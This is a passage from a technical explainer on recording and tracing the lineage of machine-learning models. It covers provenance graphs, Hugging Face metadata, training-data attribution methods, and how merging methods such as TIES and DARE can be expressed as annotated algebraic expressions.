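
The graph has 14 used edges, 7 wasGeneratedBy edges and 14 wasDerivedFrom edges. The words in brackets are roles, which PROV allows as attributes of a used edge. They distinguish W, which scored P1's training outputs, from S, which supplied P1's starting weights.

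PROV also has a text notation. In that notation, the distillation step looks like this:

```
activity(distil)
used(u1; distil, M, -, [prov:role="starting weights"])
used(u2; distil, R, -, [prov:role="training data"])
wasGeneratedBy(g1; S, distil, -)
wasDerivedFrom(S, M, distil, g1, u1)
wasDerivedFrom(S, R, distil, g1, u2)
```

A dash marks a time the makers left out. The labels u1, u2 and g1 identify individual events, so each derivation can be traced to the exact use behind it and the role recorded for that use. Two more lines could name the company responsible (an agent in PROV) and the script it followed (a plan).

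PROV allows T to be both an entity and an agent, since running software can be an agent. If the makers record T only as the agent that produced R, no derivation edge leads from R to T, and a search along derivation edges will miss the teacher. Recording T's weights as an entity that the activity used preserves the path from R to T.

B, D1, D2, T, Q and W have no generating activity in this graph. PROV's rules let software infer that some activity generated each of them, but not which one. Any account of how they were made is in other people's records.

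### Recording enough to repeat a run

The graph above shows what went into P2 but lacks the detail needed to rebuild it. To repeat a run, P2's makers need to identify the exact files and settings they used. They can identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, which changes if the contents change.

| Step | Files to identify by hash | Settings to record |
|---|---|---|
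| Fine-tuning | Starting checkpoint, training data, code | Order of the data, random seed, learning rate, number of passes, optimiser state if the run resumes an earlier one |
| Merge | Parent checkpoints, merging code | Formula, coefficient of each parent, numerical precision |
| Generating answers | Teacher checkpoint, prompts, including any standing instructions | Sampling settings, seed, length limit, rules for discarding answers |
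| Distillation | Student's starting checkpoint, teacher's answers, code | As for fine-tuning, and whether the student matched the teacher's text or its probabilities |
| Preference tuning | Starting checkpoint, reward model, prompts, code | As for fine-tuning, and the sampling settings for rollouts |

The order of the training data matters because each update starts from the result of the previous one. For instance, a model's only parameter might start at 0 and move halfway to a target value with each example. If the targets are 4 and then 8, the parameter goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5. If they are 8 and then 4, it goes to 4 and stays there. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adds a security reason to record the order, since an attacker can corrupt a model by reordering its training data. PROV can represent a dataset as a collection of entities, but its membership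 relation has no field for an item's position, so the order has to go into an attribute or a separate file.

A checkpoint file that contains only weights is enough to use a model but not always enough to continue its training exactly. The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. Many optimisers keep a running average of past gradients and continue to push the weights in that direction. If the gradient from the next batch of data is zero, a run resumed with this average still changes the weights, but a run resumed from the weights alone does not.

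Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the teacher picks each token. If another company hosts T, P2's makers can't hash T's weights, and the company may replace the model without changing its name. In that case, P2's makers should store R itself. They could then repeat the distillation, but not the step that produced the answers.

PROV can record all these details as attributes of entities, activities and most edges. But it does not define names for seeds, learning rates or merge coefficients, so two companies' records may both be valid and still be hard to compare.

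### Two queries

A search for everything upstream of P2 starts at P2 and follows wasDerivedFrom edges until it finds nothing new. P2 leads to P1 and W, and P1 leads to S and again to W. S leads to M and R. M leads to F1 and F2, and through them to B, D1 and D2, while R leads to T and Q. The search finds eight ancestor models (P1, S, M, F1, F2, B, T and W) and four datasets (R, Q, D1 and D2).

That is every other entity in the graph, so the search has ruled nothing out as a source of the tic. Following only edges whose role is "starting weights" or "merged weights" narrows the result to P1, S, M, F1, F2 and B, the models from which P2's weights descend by training or averaging. This shorter list might be useful for deciding which weight licences apply to P2, but it is unreliable for tracing the tic because it omits T, which may have passed the tic on through its answers.

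The second query runs forwards. If the makers discover a problem in D2, they need to know which models to check. The edges into D2 come from F2, and following them onwards gives M, S, P1 and P2. F1 and R are not on the list, so the makers don't need to check them if the record is complete.

A forward search can also return too much. Suppose the makers had tried several merges and chosen one with a coefficient of 1 for F1 and 0 for F2. M would then equal F1, so strictly it would not derive from F2, and nothing from D2 would reach M or any later model. But logging software that writes a derivation edge for every file a merging script opens would still record one between F2 and M, and the search would return the same five models.

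### Versions for machine learning

Several groups have added the vocabulary that PROV lacks. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) combines PROV with ML Schema, a W3C vocabulary for describing machine-learning experiments. The resulting format, PROV-ML, has paired terms for plans and runs. For example, one term describes a planned hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training), and another gives the value used in a particular run. PROV-ML also labels training, validation and testing separately.

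They tried it on models that identify geological structures in seismic images for the oil and gas industry. A backward query could start from a trained model and return the oil basin, the field and the number of image slices in its training data. The training script sent a message to the recording system at the start and end of every batch, about 15,000 messages per run. In the fastest configuration, recording added 8.6 seconds to a run of 21.3 minutes, or 0.67%. Across all the models, the project's graph grew to about 30 million statements. For each batch, the system recorded its number and its loss, a measure of the model's error, but not how the batch changed the weights.

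Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, object that PROV-ML limits users to three phases: data curation, data preparation and learning. Their library, yProv4ML, groups runs into experiments and divides each run into contexts. It includes contexts for training, validation and testing, and users can define others, so the makers of P2 could add contexts for merging and distillation. The library records output files, fixed settings, and measurements that change during training, such as loss and energy use. It writes them in a standard JSON format for PROV that other tools can read. Padovani and colleagues say developers often skip such records because collecting them takes work and can slow training, and the benefits are often neither immediate nor obvious.

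PROV-ML and yProv4ML mostly describe what happens within projects and runs. *MGit*, which Hao, Mendoza and colleagues (2023) modelled on the version-control program git, describes relations between finished models. Its lineage graph uses one kind of edge to link a model to the one it was made from, and another to link successive versions of the same model. Each model can also have a creation function, which is code that rebuilds it from its parents through a process such as fine-tuning, compression or distillation.

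This makes the graph executable. If B's publisher releases a corrected version, MGit can rebuild the models downstream of B in order. In the toy pipeline, it would rebuild F1 and F2, merge them once both were ready, and continue to P2. R would stay unchanged, because T does not descend from B. Rebuilding takes longer than setting a token to zero in a polynomial, which gives a new answer at once, because MGit has to repeat the training.

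MGit can also test successive models in a chain to find the first one that fails. P2's makers could use this to find the step at which the tic appeared. Skipping some models makes the search faster, but the result is reliable only if the tic persists in all later models once it appears. Hao and colleagues found that such searches were up to 1.5 times as fast as testing the models in order, and they expected a greater speedup with longer chains.

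Much of the 2023 paper concerned storage. MGit stores identical blocks of parameters only once and can store the rest as compressed differences between parent and child. This reduced the space needed for the test collections by up to a factor of seven, with a small loss of precision. If a model has no recorded parent, MGit compares it with the models already in the graph and attaches it to the most similar one. It correctly placed 22 of 23 language models from Hugging Face. Because the method picks a single parent, it would record only one of the two parents of a merge like M.

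Other proposals start from model lakes, which are large collections of different models and related data, named by analogy with the "data lakes" in which companies keep raw data of many kinds. One task that Pal and colleagues define for a model lake is building a directed graph that shows which models are versions of which others, with edges that can describe the transformation. Garouani, Ravat and Valles-Parlangeau (2025), in *Model Lake*, object that this vision neglects the life cycle of the data. Their design, for use inside an organisation, has separate zones for data, analysis and governance. They define a model's lineage as the combined lineage of its data, its code and the model itself.

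C2PA, an industry coalition that develops signed provenance records for media, has published guidance on applying those records to models. A model's record lists its "ingredients", which for a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model, has the same two ingredients. C2PA recommends treating intermediate checkpoints as separate assets, each with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. This would let users trace two releases back to a shared checkpoint. The guidance has no section on merging or distillation, and it leaves model ensembles, in which several models produce an output together, to a future version.

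### What Hugging Face's metadata can express

When Hao and colleagues published MGit, they wrote that widely used systems, including Hugging Face, stored no information about how models depended on each other. Hugging Face now records these links for many of its models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used Hugging Face's family trees in a study of 1.86 million models. One tree, for an IBM language model, connects 147 models.

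The main field is base_model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that it can hold one model or a list, and that the site infers one of four relations (adapter, merge, quantized or finetune) unless the uploader sets it. A quantized model stores its weights at lower precision to save memory. Hugging Face's May notice, *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026), lists the same four relations, which do not include distillation.

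A separate field lists training datasets, and another can point to a newer version of the model. With these fields, the makers of P2 could record the following:

| Model | base_model | Relation | Datasets | What has no field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | B | finetune | D1 | Data order, seed |
| M | F1, F2 | merge | none | Coefficients |
| S | M | finetune | R | The teacher T |
| P1 | S | finetune | none | The reward model W |
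| P2 | P1 | finetune | none | The reward model W |

The makers can describe the missing details in the text of the model card, but software that follows base_model links won't find them. An automatic search from P2 would reach P1, S, M, F1, F2 and B, but miss T and W. The search by weights in the PROV graph gives the same result, though in PROV the makers could widen the search. Adding T to S's base_model field would not help much, because the site represents a merge as a list of two base models, and a reader could conclude that S contains a share of T's weights.

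The gap matters because distillation is now common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model. The four relations can link such a model to Qwen or Llama as a "finetune", but none of them can express its link to R1.

### What an edge leaves out

PROV can represent fine-tuning, merging, distillation and preference tuning, because each one uses some entities and generates another. But the edges don't show how much the output inherits from each input. Merging F1 = (3, 1) and F2 = (1, 5) with equal coefficients gives M = (2, 3). Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 give M = (2.8, 1.4), but the nodes and edges are the same. Recording the coefficients as attributes determines M's weights exactly, but doesn't show whether M has the tic. Similarly, the edge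 from S to R is the same whether the tic occurs in all of T's answers or in none.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a parent language model on deliberately distorted text, then used the original creation functions to rebuild its children, one for each of several language tasks. In most, but not all, combinations of task and distortion, the new children were more accurate on distorted text than the old ones. The children's own training data contained no distortions, so those that improved had probably inherited some robustness from the parent. Every child had the same kind of edge to the parent, so only testing could show which ones had improved.

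## Fine-tuning: how far exact tracing goes through training

In the PROV graph of the toy pipeline, the edge from F1 to D1 doesn't show which examples in D1 mattered, or what F1 would have been without them. Provenance polynomials can provide this information if a training update consists only of additions and multiplications. For the simplest models, one can attach a token to each training example, carry the tokens through the whole training run, and delete examples afterwards by setting their tokens to zero.

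### Tokens in matrix arithmetic

Training programs usually store examples as the rows of a matrix and calculate with whole matrices at once. Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, showed how to annotate such calculations, building on the annotated sums that give a department's total salary. Just as p1⊗20 attaches a token to a number, p * A attaches one to a matrix A. A salary total needs only addition, but training also multiplies matrices, so the method needs a rule for products:

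(p * A)(q * B) = (p·q) * (AB)

To give each example its own token, one splits the dataset into a sum of matrices, each containing one example's row and zeros everywhere else.

A regression with one weight and two training examples is small enough to work by hand. The model multiplies its input by the weight w to predict an output. Both examples have the input 1. The first has the target 1 and the token p, and the second has the target 3 and the token q. The weight starts at 0, and each step subtracts 0.25 times the summed errors, where an error is the prediction minus the target. With tokens, each step replaces w by

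w − 0.25·(p²(w − 1) + q²(w − 3)).

Each token appears squared because the update multiplies an example's error by its input, and both carry the token. The first step gives 0.25p² + 0.75q². The second gives

(0.25p² + 0.75q²)(2 − 0.25p² − 0.25q²).

With both tokens at 1, the weight is 1.5. Setting q to 0 gives 0.4375, which matches retraining on the first example alone, where the weight is 0.25 after one step and 0.4375 after two. The minus signs don't break any semiring law because they apply to the numbers, not the tokens.

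### How the expressions grow

Multiplying out the second expression gives 0.5p² + 1.5q² − 0.0625p⁴ − 0.25p²q² − 0.1875q⁴. This has five terms, up from two after the first step. A third step would give nine, and a tenth 65. With 100 examples of the same kind, ten steps would produce about 47 trillion terms. The factored form is far shorter, but evaluating it means repeating the training steps, so it has little advantage over a complete training archive.

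Some coefficients also grow without limit. The coefficient of p² is 0.25 after one step and rises by 0.25 with every further step, although the weight settles at 2. Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, proved that annotated expressions need not converge even when the weights do. Adding the law p·p = p guarantees convergence, on average over the random choice of batches, but the record then no longer shows how often the run used an example. Deletion still works, because it only requires setting p to 0 or 1, and both equal their own squares.

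Under this law, the two-step expression simplifies to 0.4375p + 1.3125q − 0.25pq, and with more training it approaches p + 3q − 2pq. Two examples need at most three terms, however long the run. But there can be a term for every group of examples, so 100 examples could still need more than 10³⁰ terms.

### PrIU: deleting examples without full retraining

Wu and colleagues avoided writing out the expressions. Their system, PrIU, uses the annotated update rule to decide what to store during training. For linear regression, the rule is

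W′ = ((1 − ηλ)I − (2η/B) Σ pᵢ² * xᵢxᵢᵀ) W + (2η/B) Σ pᵢ² * xᵢyᵢ.

W and W′ are the annotated weights before and after the step, η is the learning rate, λ sets a penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. The sums run over the B examples in the current batch, with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ.

Because these sums contain training data but no weights, PrIU can calculate them once per batch during the original run and store them in compressed form. To delete some examples, it subtracts their share from the stored sums and repeats the steps. This takes less computation than retraining when few examples are deleted. A second version, for models with few parameters, saves more by replacing much of the repeated matrix arithmetic with a shortcut.

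Dividing by the batch size B takes some care because deletion makes a batch smaller and a semiring has no division. Wu and colleagues write B as a sum of tokens and replace it with a number once they know which examples remain. Whether an update averages or sums the errors can change the result of a deletion. In the toy regression, subtracting half the average error gives 1.5 after two steps with both examples, the same as the summed version. Without the second example, it gives 0.75, whereas the summed version gives 0.4375.

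The update rule for logistic regression, which predicts categories, contains the nonlinear function 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). PrIU divides the range from −20 to 20 into a million intervals and replaces the function in each with a straight line, ax + b. Because x depends on the weights, deleting a training example can move x to a different interval. PrIU still uses the a and b from the original run, so its results for logistic regression are approximate. Wu and colleagues proved that the average error stays small if the intervals are short and only a small share of the data is deleted.

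In tests, PrIU updated linear regression models up to about 100 times as fast as retraining. For logistic regression, the speedup reached about 23 times with batches of 10,000 examples but only about 6 times with batches of 200. The speedup was 2.6 times for an image classifier with about 30,000 parameters, and PrIU was only 10% faster than retraining on a dataset in which most values were zero. These timings exclude the initial collection of the stored sums. For the image classifier, PrIU also needed about 34 times as much memory as retraining.

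Even with 20% of the examples deleted, PrIU's models matched the retrained models' accuracy on validation data. The parameters could still differ slightly, and on one dataset two of the 58 had the opposite sign. Equal accuracy would not be enough for someone tracing a verbal tic, since two models with the same score can behave differently on a particular prompt. Wu and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work.

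### What breaks in a neural network

In linear regression, each update multiplies the old weights by data and adds more data. A two-layer network is harder to trace, even if it predicts u·v·x from just two weights, u and v. The update to u contains the product v·u·v, and all three factors carry tokens from earlier steps. The highest power of a token is 2 after the first step, 8 after the second and 26 after the third. After ten steps it is 59,048, compared with 20 in linear regression.

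Real networks also apply functions that are not polynomials. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. The comparison tokens used to test a department's total could represent it, but the record would need a separate comparison for every unit, example and training step.

Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of each parameter's updates. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Semirings have neither division nor square roots. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing an example also changes these averages, and that the change carries over into later steps. One example can therefore alter how much the model learns from another.

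The order of the data matters too. Take the earlier parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each of the targets 4 and 8. With tokens p for the target 4 and q for the target 8, the result is

2p² + 4q² − p²q² if 4 comes first, and 2p² + 4q² − 2p²q² if 8 comes first.

Only the joint term differs between the two orders, so deleting either example gives the same answer in both. But an expression recorded for one order gives the wrong weight for the other. Deletion can also change the order if the training program reshuffles the shortened list.

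Computer arithmetic does not quite satisfy the semiring laws either, because it rounds. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1 twice gives 1.00, but adding 0.008 once gives 1.01. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so repeating a run can produce slightly different weights. Deng and colleagues found this error small compared with the errors of attribution methods. It also affects retraining, so even retraining is not an exact reference.

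Dependency provenance works for all these operations because it records only which inputs could affect an output. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) describes a system that does this for numpy, a Python library for arrays. Each number in a result inherits the labels of all the numbers used to calculate it. In an image-processing program, this can trace a bright spot back to a small group of neighbouring pixels. The tracking made operations on separate cells up to 5 times slower and sums along an axis up to 44 times slower.

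In a neural network, however, labels spread quickly. The first update typically mixes every example in the batch into every weight, and later updates add labels but never remove any. After one pass through D1, nearly every weight in F1 would depend on every example. This is correct but no more informative than assuming that every output of the run depends on every input. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) describes this black-box assumption as typical in workflow provenance.

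### A parent model has no natural zero

The deletion test is even harder for the starting checkpoint. In the regression, one could give the starting weight its own token and set that token to zero. Training would then start from 0, which is a sensible starting point. But in the network that predicts u·v·x, starting with u = v = 0 makes both gradients zero, so the model can't learn from any data. Zero weights are therefore still a particular parent, in this case a useless one, rather than the absence of a parent.

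Removing B from F1's history therefore requires naming a replacement. P2's makers could use an earlier checkpoint of B to test whether the tic entered late in B's training, or another company's base model to test whether D1 produces the tic there too. They could also start from random weights, but a fine-tuning dataset is usually too small to teach a model to write at all, so the absence of the tic would prove little. A record of such a test should include both the replacement and the result.

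The effect of a training example also depends on the parent. If the toy regression starts at 4 instead of 0, the weight after two steps is 2.5 with both examples and 2.6875 without the second. Removing the second example therefore raises the weight, whereas with a start of 0 it lowered the weight from 1.5 to 0.4375. This means one cannot record an example's effect once and reuse it for other parents.

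### Influence estimates

One way to stop the expressions growing is to keep only the first-order effect of each example. *Dual-Number Associative Arrays for One-Pass Provenance and Sensitivity* (Habashy, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) gives an algebraic form of this idea that works for any commutative semiring. Each value carries an extra term in ε, where ε² = 0, so higher powers disappear. In ordinary arithmetic, the coefficient of ε is a slope. In the toy regression, replacing q² with 1 + ε and p² with 1 gives 1.5 + 0.875ε, so giving the second example slightly more weight raises the result by 0.875 times the increase. Habashy and colleagues tested their method on shortest paths in graphs, not on training.

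An influence estimate uses such slopes to predict the result of a deletion. In the form used by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, it is

f̂(a) = f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂aᵢ)(aᵢ − 1).

Here aᵢ multiplies example i's contribution to the training loss, so 1 keeps the example and 0 deletes it. The slopes ∂f/∂aᵢ are evaluated at the original run, where every aᵢ is 1. The function f can be any single number measured on the finished model. P2's makers might use the average probability the model gives the tic over a set of prompts.

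The toy regression shows what the approximation costs.

| Examples deleted | Exact weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First | 1.3125 | 1.375 |
| Second | 0.4375 | 0.625 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimate adds the examples' separate effects, so it leaves out their interaction. It is also less accurate for the second example, which has the larger effect.

Unrolled differentiation finds the slopes by following each change through the remaining steps. Deng and colleagues give the formula for plain gradient descent. If an example is missing from one update, the loss on a test example changes by approximately

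η · gₜₑₛₜᵀ · Π(I − ηₜHₜ) · gₑₓ.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with gₑₓ, the missing example's gradient at that update. The product carries the change through every later step, where Hₜ describes how the gradient responds to a change in the weights. Then gₜₑₛₜ converts the change in the final weights into a change in the test loss.

In the toy regression, the second example moves the weight by 0.75 in the first step. The second step halves that difference to 0.375, and the example moves the weight by a further 0.5, which gives the slope of 0.875. Deleting the example altogether lowers the weight by more, 1.0625, because without the first pull the weight is further from 3 at the second step, where the example's pull would have been stronger.

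Ilyas and Engstrom calculate the slopes exactly by working backwards through the training run. Their method includes the optimiser's running averages, and one backward pass gives the slope of f for every training example. In practice, each choice of f takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. The method requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the data, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training setups don't meet this condition, and finding a suitable variant can take work.

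They also fix the starting weights and the order of the data. If these vary, an estimate can only predict an average over the models that could result. P2's makers want to know about the specific model they have, so they need the seed and data order from its original run.

### How closely the estimates match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method on Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, after fine-tuning a small set of added weights on three instruction datasets. They repeatedly deleted a random 1% of the data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with those the method predicted. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.97. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method's predictions became less accurate as they deleted more data, up to 20%.

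Ranking individual examples is harder. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three language models further on 512 short Wikipedia passages, in 16 updates. They replayed the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other passages. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's estimates and these changes.

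| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

AdamW-influence is an unrolled method that Deng and colleagues designed for AdamW, and three of its developers also worked on this evaluation. EK-FAC uses only the final checkpoint and an approximation of the loss curvature around it. On the two larger models, the most accurate methods ran out of memory on a 183-gigabyte GPU. The sampled version fit, and on GPT-2 it took 28 seconds instead of 19 minutes.

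A correlation of 0.63 could help P2's makers choose which examples to test first, but it would not justify blaming a particular example. The conditions were also favourable, because the runs were very short and Liu and colleagues used high-precision arithmetic and switched off random elements of training.

Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after an example is used. When they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model, AdamW-influence achieved a correlation of 0.665 at a learning rate of 0.0000005, but only 0.276 at 0.000006. A formula that treated AdamW as plain gradient descent scored 0.330 and 0.156 at the same learning rates. Without the optimiser and learning rate in the provenance record, a reader would lack the information needed to choose a formula and judge its reliability.

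Some questions don't require an estimate. Without D1 there would have been no first fine-tuning run, so F1 would be B. The makers can therefore test B, and if it already has the tic, D1 did not introduce it. Estimates are more useful for finding which part of D1 had an effect.

### Tracing across several training stages

The tic may have come from text that B's publisher used years before F1 existed. Tracing it that far requires knowing how the text changed B and how fine-tuning affected that change. In the toy regression, raising the starting weight by 1 raises the weight after two steps by 0.25, so an earlier example that raised the starting weight by 2 would raise the final weight by 0.5. In a real model, both parts of this calculation involve all the parameters.

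Methods that work only from a finished model have another problem. The usual influence formula assumes that the weights minimise the loss on the data being traced, but fine-tuning moves them towards the minimum of a different loss. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that links a fine-tuned model's predictions to examples from its pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) adapts the approach to language models whose fine-tuning changes every weight.

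MAGIC starts from a fixed set of weights, so it doesn't estimate the influence of the data used to produce them. For Gemma-2B, its estimates covered the instruction data but none of the text Google had trained the model on. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes make training smoother by running a few hundred ordinary steps first and using the result as the starting point. The estimates then also leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

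Influence also varies within a single stage. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how strongly different kinds of text moved a model towards its final parameters, using 154 checkpoints from each of 18 variants of the Pythia language models. Literature had more influence early in training, and scientific and technical text had more later. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that moving a model towards its final parameters is different from producing a particular behaviour.

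Matlin and colleagues also distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing one mixture of data with another. An estimate for one change may not hold for the others. They discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. If P2's tic had a similarly scattered origin, a record that identified only whole documents would be too coarse to find it.

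All these methods assume that deleting one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. That assumption fails when a model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning. The methods also assume access to the data. If B's publisher keeps its weights and training methods secret, outsiders can train a substitute model and calculate influence on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that this worked fairly well if the substitute had the same general architecture, even at a different size. It failed when the architectures differed, even when they trained the substitute to imitate the original's outputs. They always assumed that the outsider had the full training dataset. P2's makers would have D1 and D2, but probably not the data used to train B.

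## Merging: what a recipe says about weights and about behaviour

The algebra of provenance suits merging much better than training, because a merge is usually one short calculation on finished weights, while a training run makes thousands of updates, each dependent on the one before. For several common merging methods, P2's makers can write M as an exact expression in its parents, delete a parent, and compute the new weights without any training. The expression doesn't show whether those weights produce the verbal tic.

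### Five merging methods

Weight averaging can also count the parents unequally. The equal average of F1 = (3, 1) and F2 = (1, 5) was M = (2, 3). With coefficients of 0.6 for F1 and 0.4 for F2, M becomes (2.2, 2.6).

Task arithmetic adds up changes instead of whole models. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its base model, so F1 has the task vector (2, 0) and F2 has (0, 4). The merge multiplies each task vector by a coefficient and adds the results to the base:

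M = B + 0.6(2, 0) + 0.4(0, 4) = (2.2, 2.6).

The coefficients need not sum to 1, and they can be negative. Crisostomi gives the example of fine-tuning a model on toxic text and then subtracting its task vector to make the base model less toxic. A lineage graph would list the toxic model as a parent of the result, even though the merge moved the base model's weights away from the toxic model's.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a plain average gives (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either parent, while SLERP gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length as both. If the angle between the parents is Ω, the point a fraction t of the way along is

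[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] F1 + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] F2.

The toy models are about 60° apart, so at the halfway point both coefficients are 0.58 and the result is (2.31, 3.47). Real parents are usually much closer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that fine-tuned models with a shared base typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. At 0.99 both coefficients are 0.501, so SLERP is almost the same as averaging.

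*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method for models that change the same parameter in opposite directions. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out its steps:

1. In each task vector, replace the smallest changes with zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the base model.

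If three models change a parameter by +5, −3 and −4, the total is negative (−2), so TIES discards the +5 and averages −3 and −4 to get −3.5.

Before merging, DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p, which keeps the expected value the same. With p = 0.5, the 4 in F2's task vector becomes either 0 or 8. If the makers use DARE on F2 alone and keep the coefficient of 0.4, M's second parameter is either 1 or 4.2, with an average of 2.6. Large models still work surprisingly well after this because the random errors are spread over so many parameters. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) reports tests in which the internal vectors for input tokens kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original model's in every layer, even after DARE dropped 90% of the changes. Skipping the division usually made results worse. Many people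 apply DARE first and then TIES.

### Merges as annotated expressions

With tokens b, f1 and f2 for the three models, the task-arithmetic merge is a semimodule expression of the same kind as the salary totals:

M = b⊗(1, 1) + f1⊗(1.2, 0) + f2⊗(0, 1.6).

The vectors are already multiplied by their coefficients. Setting f2 to 0 gives (2.2, 1). Zero has a clear meaning here, because a task vector of zero describes a model with the same weights as the base. Setting the token b to zero still has no natural meaning, since neither task vector could exist without B.

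A weighted average gives the same M through a different expression, f1⊗(1.8, 0.6) + f2⊗(0.4, 2). Setting f2 to 0 now leaves (1.8, 0.6), which is F1 with every weight shrunk to 60%. The plain average fails in the same way, because deleting F2 but still dividing by 2 gives (1.5, 0.5). The solution is to annotate the divisor too, as Amsterdamer and colleagues do when they derive an average from a sum and a count. For the weighted average, the divisor is f1⊗0.6 + f2⊗0.4. Deleting F2 reduces it from 1 to 0.6, and dividing (1.8, 0.6) by 0.6 gives (3, 1), which is F1.

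| Expression recorded for M = (2.2, 2.6) | M without F2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Base plus task vectors | (2.2, 1) | F2 never moved from the base |
| Weighted average, fixed divisor | (1.8, 0.6) | None: F1 has merely shrunk |
| Weighted average, annotated divisor | (3, 1) | F1 is the only model left |

A record that lists the parents and the coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 determines M's weights. To determine the result of a deletion, the record must also name the merging formula.

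Task vectors can contain negative numbers, so their contributions can cancel, which never happens in a provenance polynomial for a positive query. If two task vectors change a parameter by +4 and −4 and have equal coefficients, the merged model keeps the base value. Removing either task vector from the merge changes that value. An unchanged parameter in the merged model therefore does not show that the parameter was unchanged in the parents.

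In SLERP, each parent's coefficient depends on the angle between the two parents' weight vectors, so the merge doesn't split into one fixed term per parent. Without F2, there is no angle and nothing to interpolate, so the makers have to decide what the merge would have been.

TIES needs comparison tokens, because the changes it keeps depend on the sign of a total. Let p, q and r be the tokens of the three models that change a parameter by +5, −3 and −4. The total is

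s = p⊗5 + q⊗(−3) + r⊗(−4),

and the merged change, before scaling, is

([s > 0]·p⊗5 + [s < 0]·(q⊗(−3) + r⊗(−4))) / ([s > 0]·p + [s < 0]·(q + r)).

With all three models, s is −2 and the change is −3.5. Deleting one model by setting r to 0 makes s equal to 2, so TIES now uses a model it had ignored, and the change becomes +5.

Amsterdamer and colleagues present their method with equality tests but note that it extends to other comparisons, such as "greater than". Every parameter needs its own comparison, so a model with seven billion parameters needs seven billion comparisons. Storing the task vectors and running TIES again is simpler. Trimming adds no further comparisons as long as each token stands for a whole model, because TIES trims each task vector separately. If the tokens stood for training examples, deleting one could change which entries were smallest and therefore trimmed.

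DARE causes less trouble, because once the record includes the random choices, or the seed that produced them, the thinned task vector is an ordinary vector and the expression is as simple as before. But if a program draws the choices for all parents from a single stream of random numbers, rerunning it without the first parent changes which entries it drops from the others.

### Merging models that are already merges

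People often merge models that are themselves merges. Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, tested whether the order of merging matters. He checked 26 merging methods against three algebraic laws, using 4×4 matrices.

| Law | Meaning | Methods that obeyed it |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Swapping the two parents changes nothing | 21 |
| Idempotency | Merging a model with itself returns that model | 14 |
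| Associativity | The grouping of three models makes no difference | 1 |

When models are averaged in pairs, the result depends on the grouping, because the last model added gets half the weight. With a third model, F3 = (5, 3), averaging F1 with F2 and then the result with F3 gives (3.5, 3). Averaging F2 with F3 first, and then the result with F1, gives (3, 2.5). Averaging all three at once gives (3, 3).

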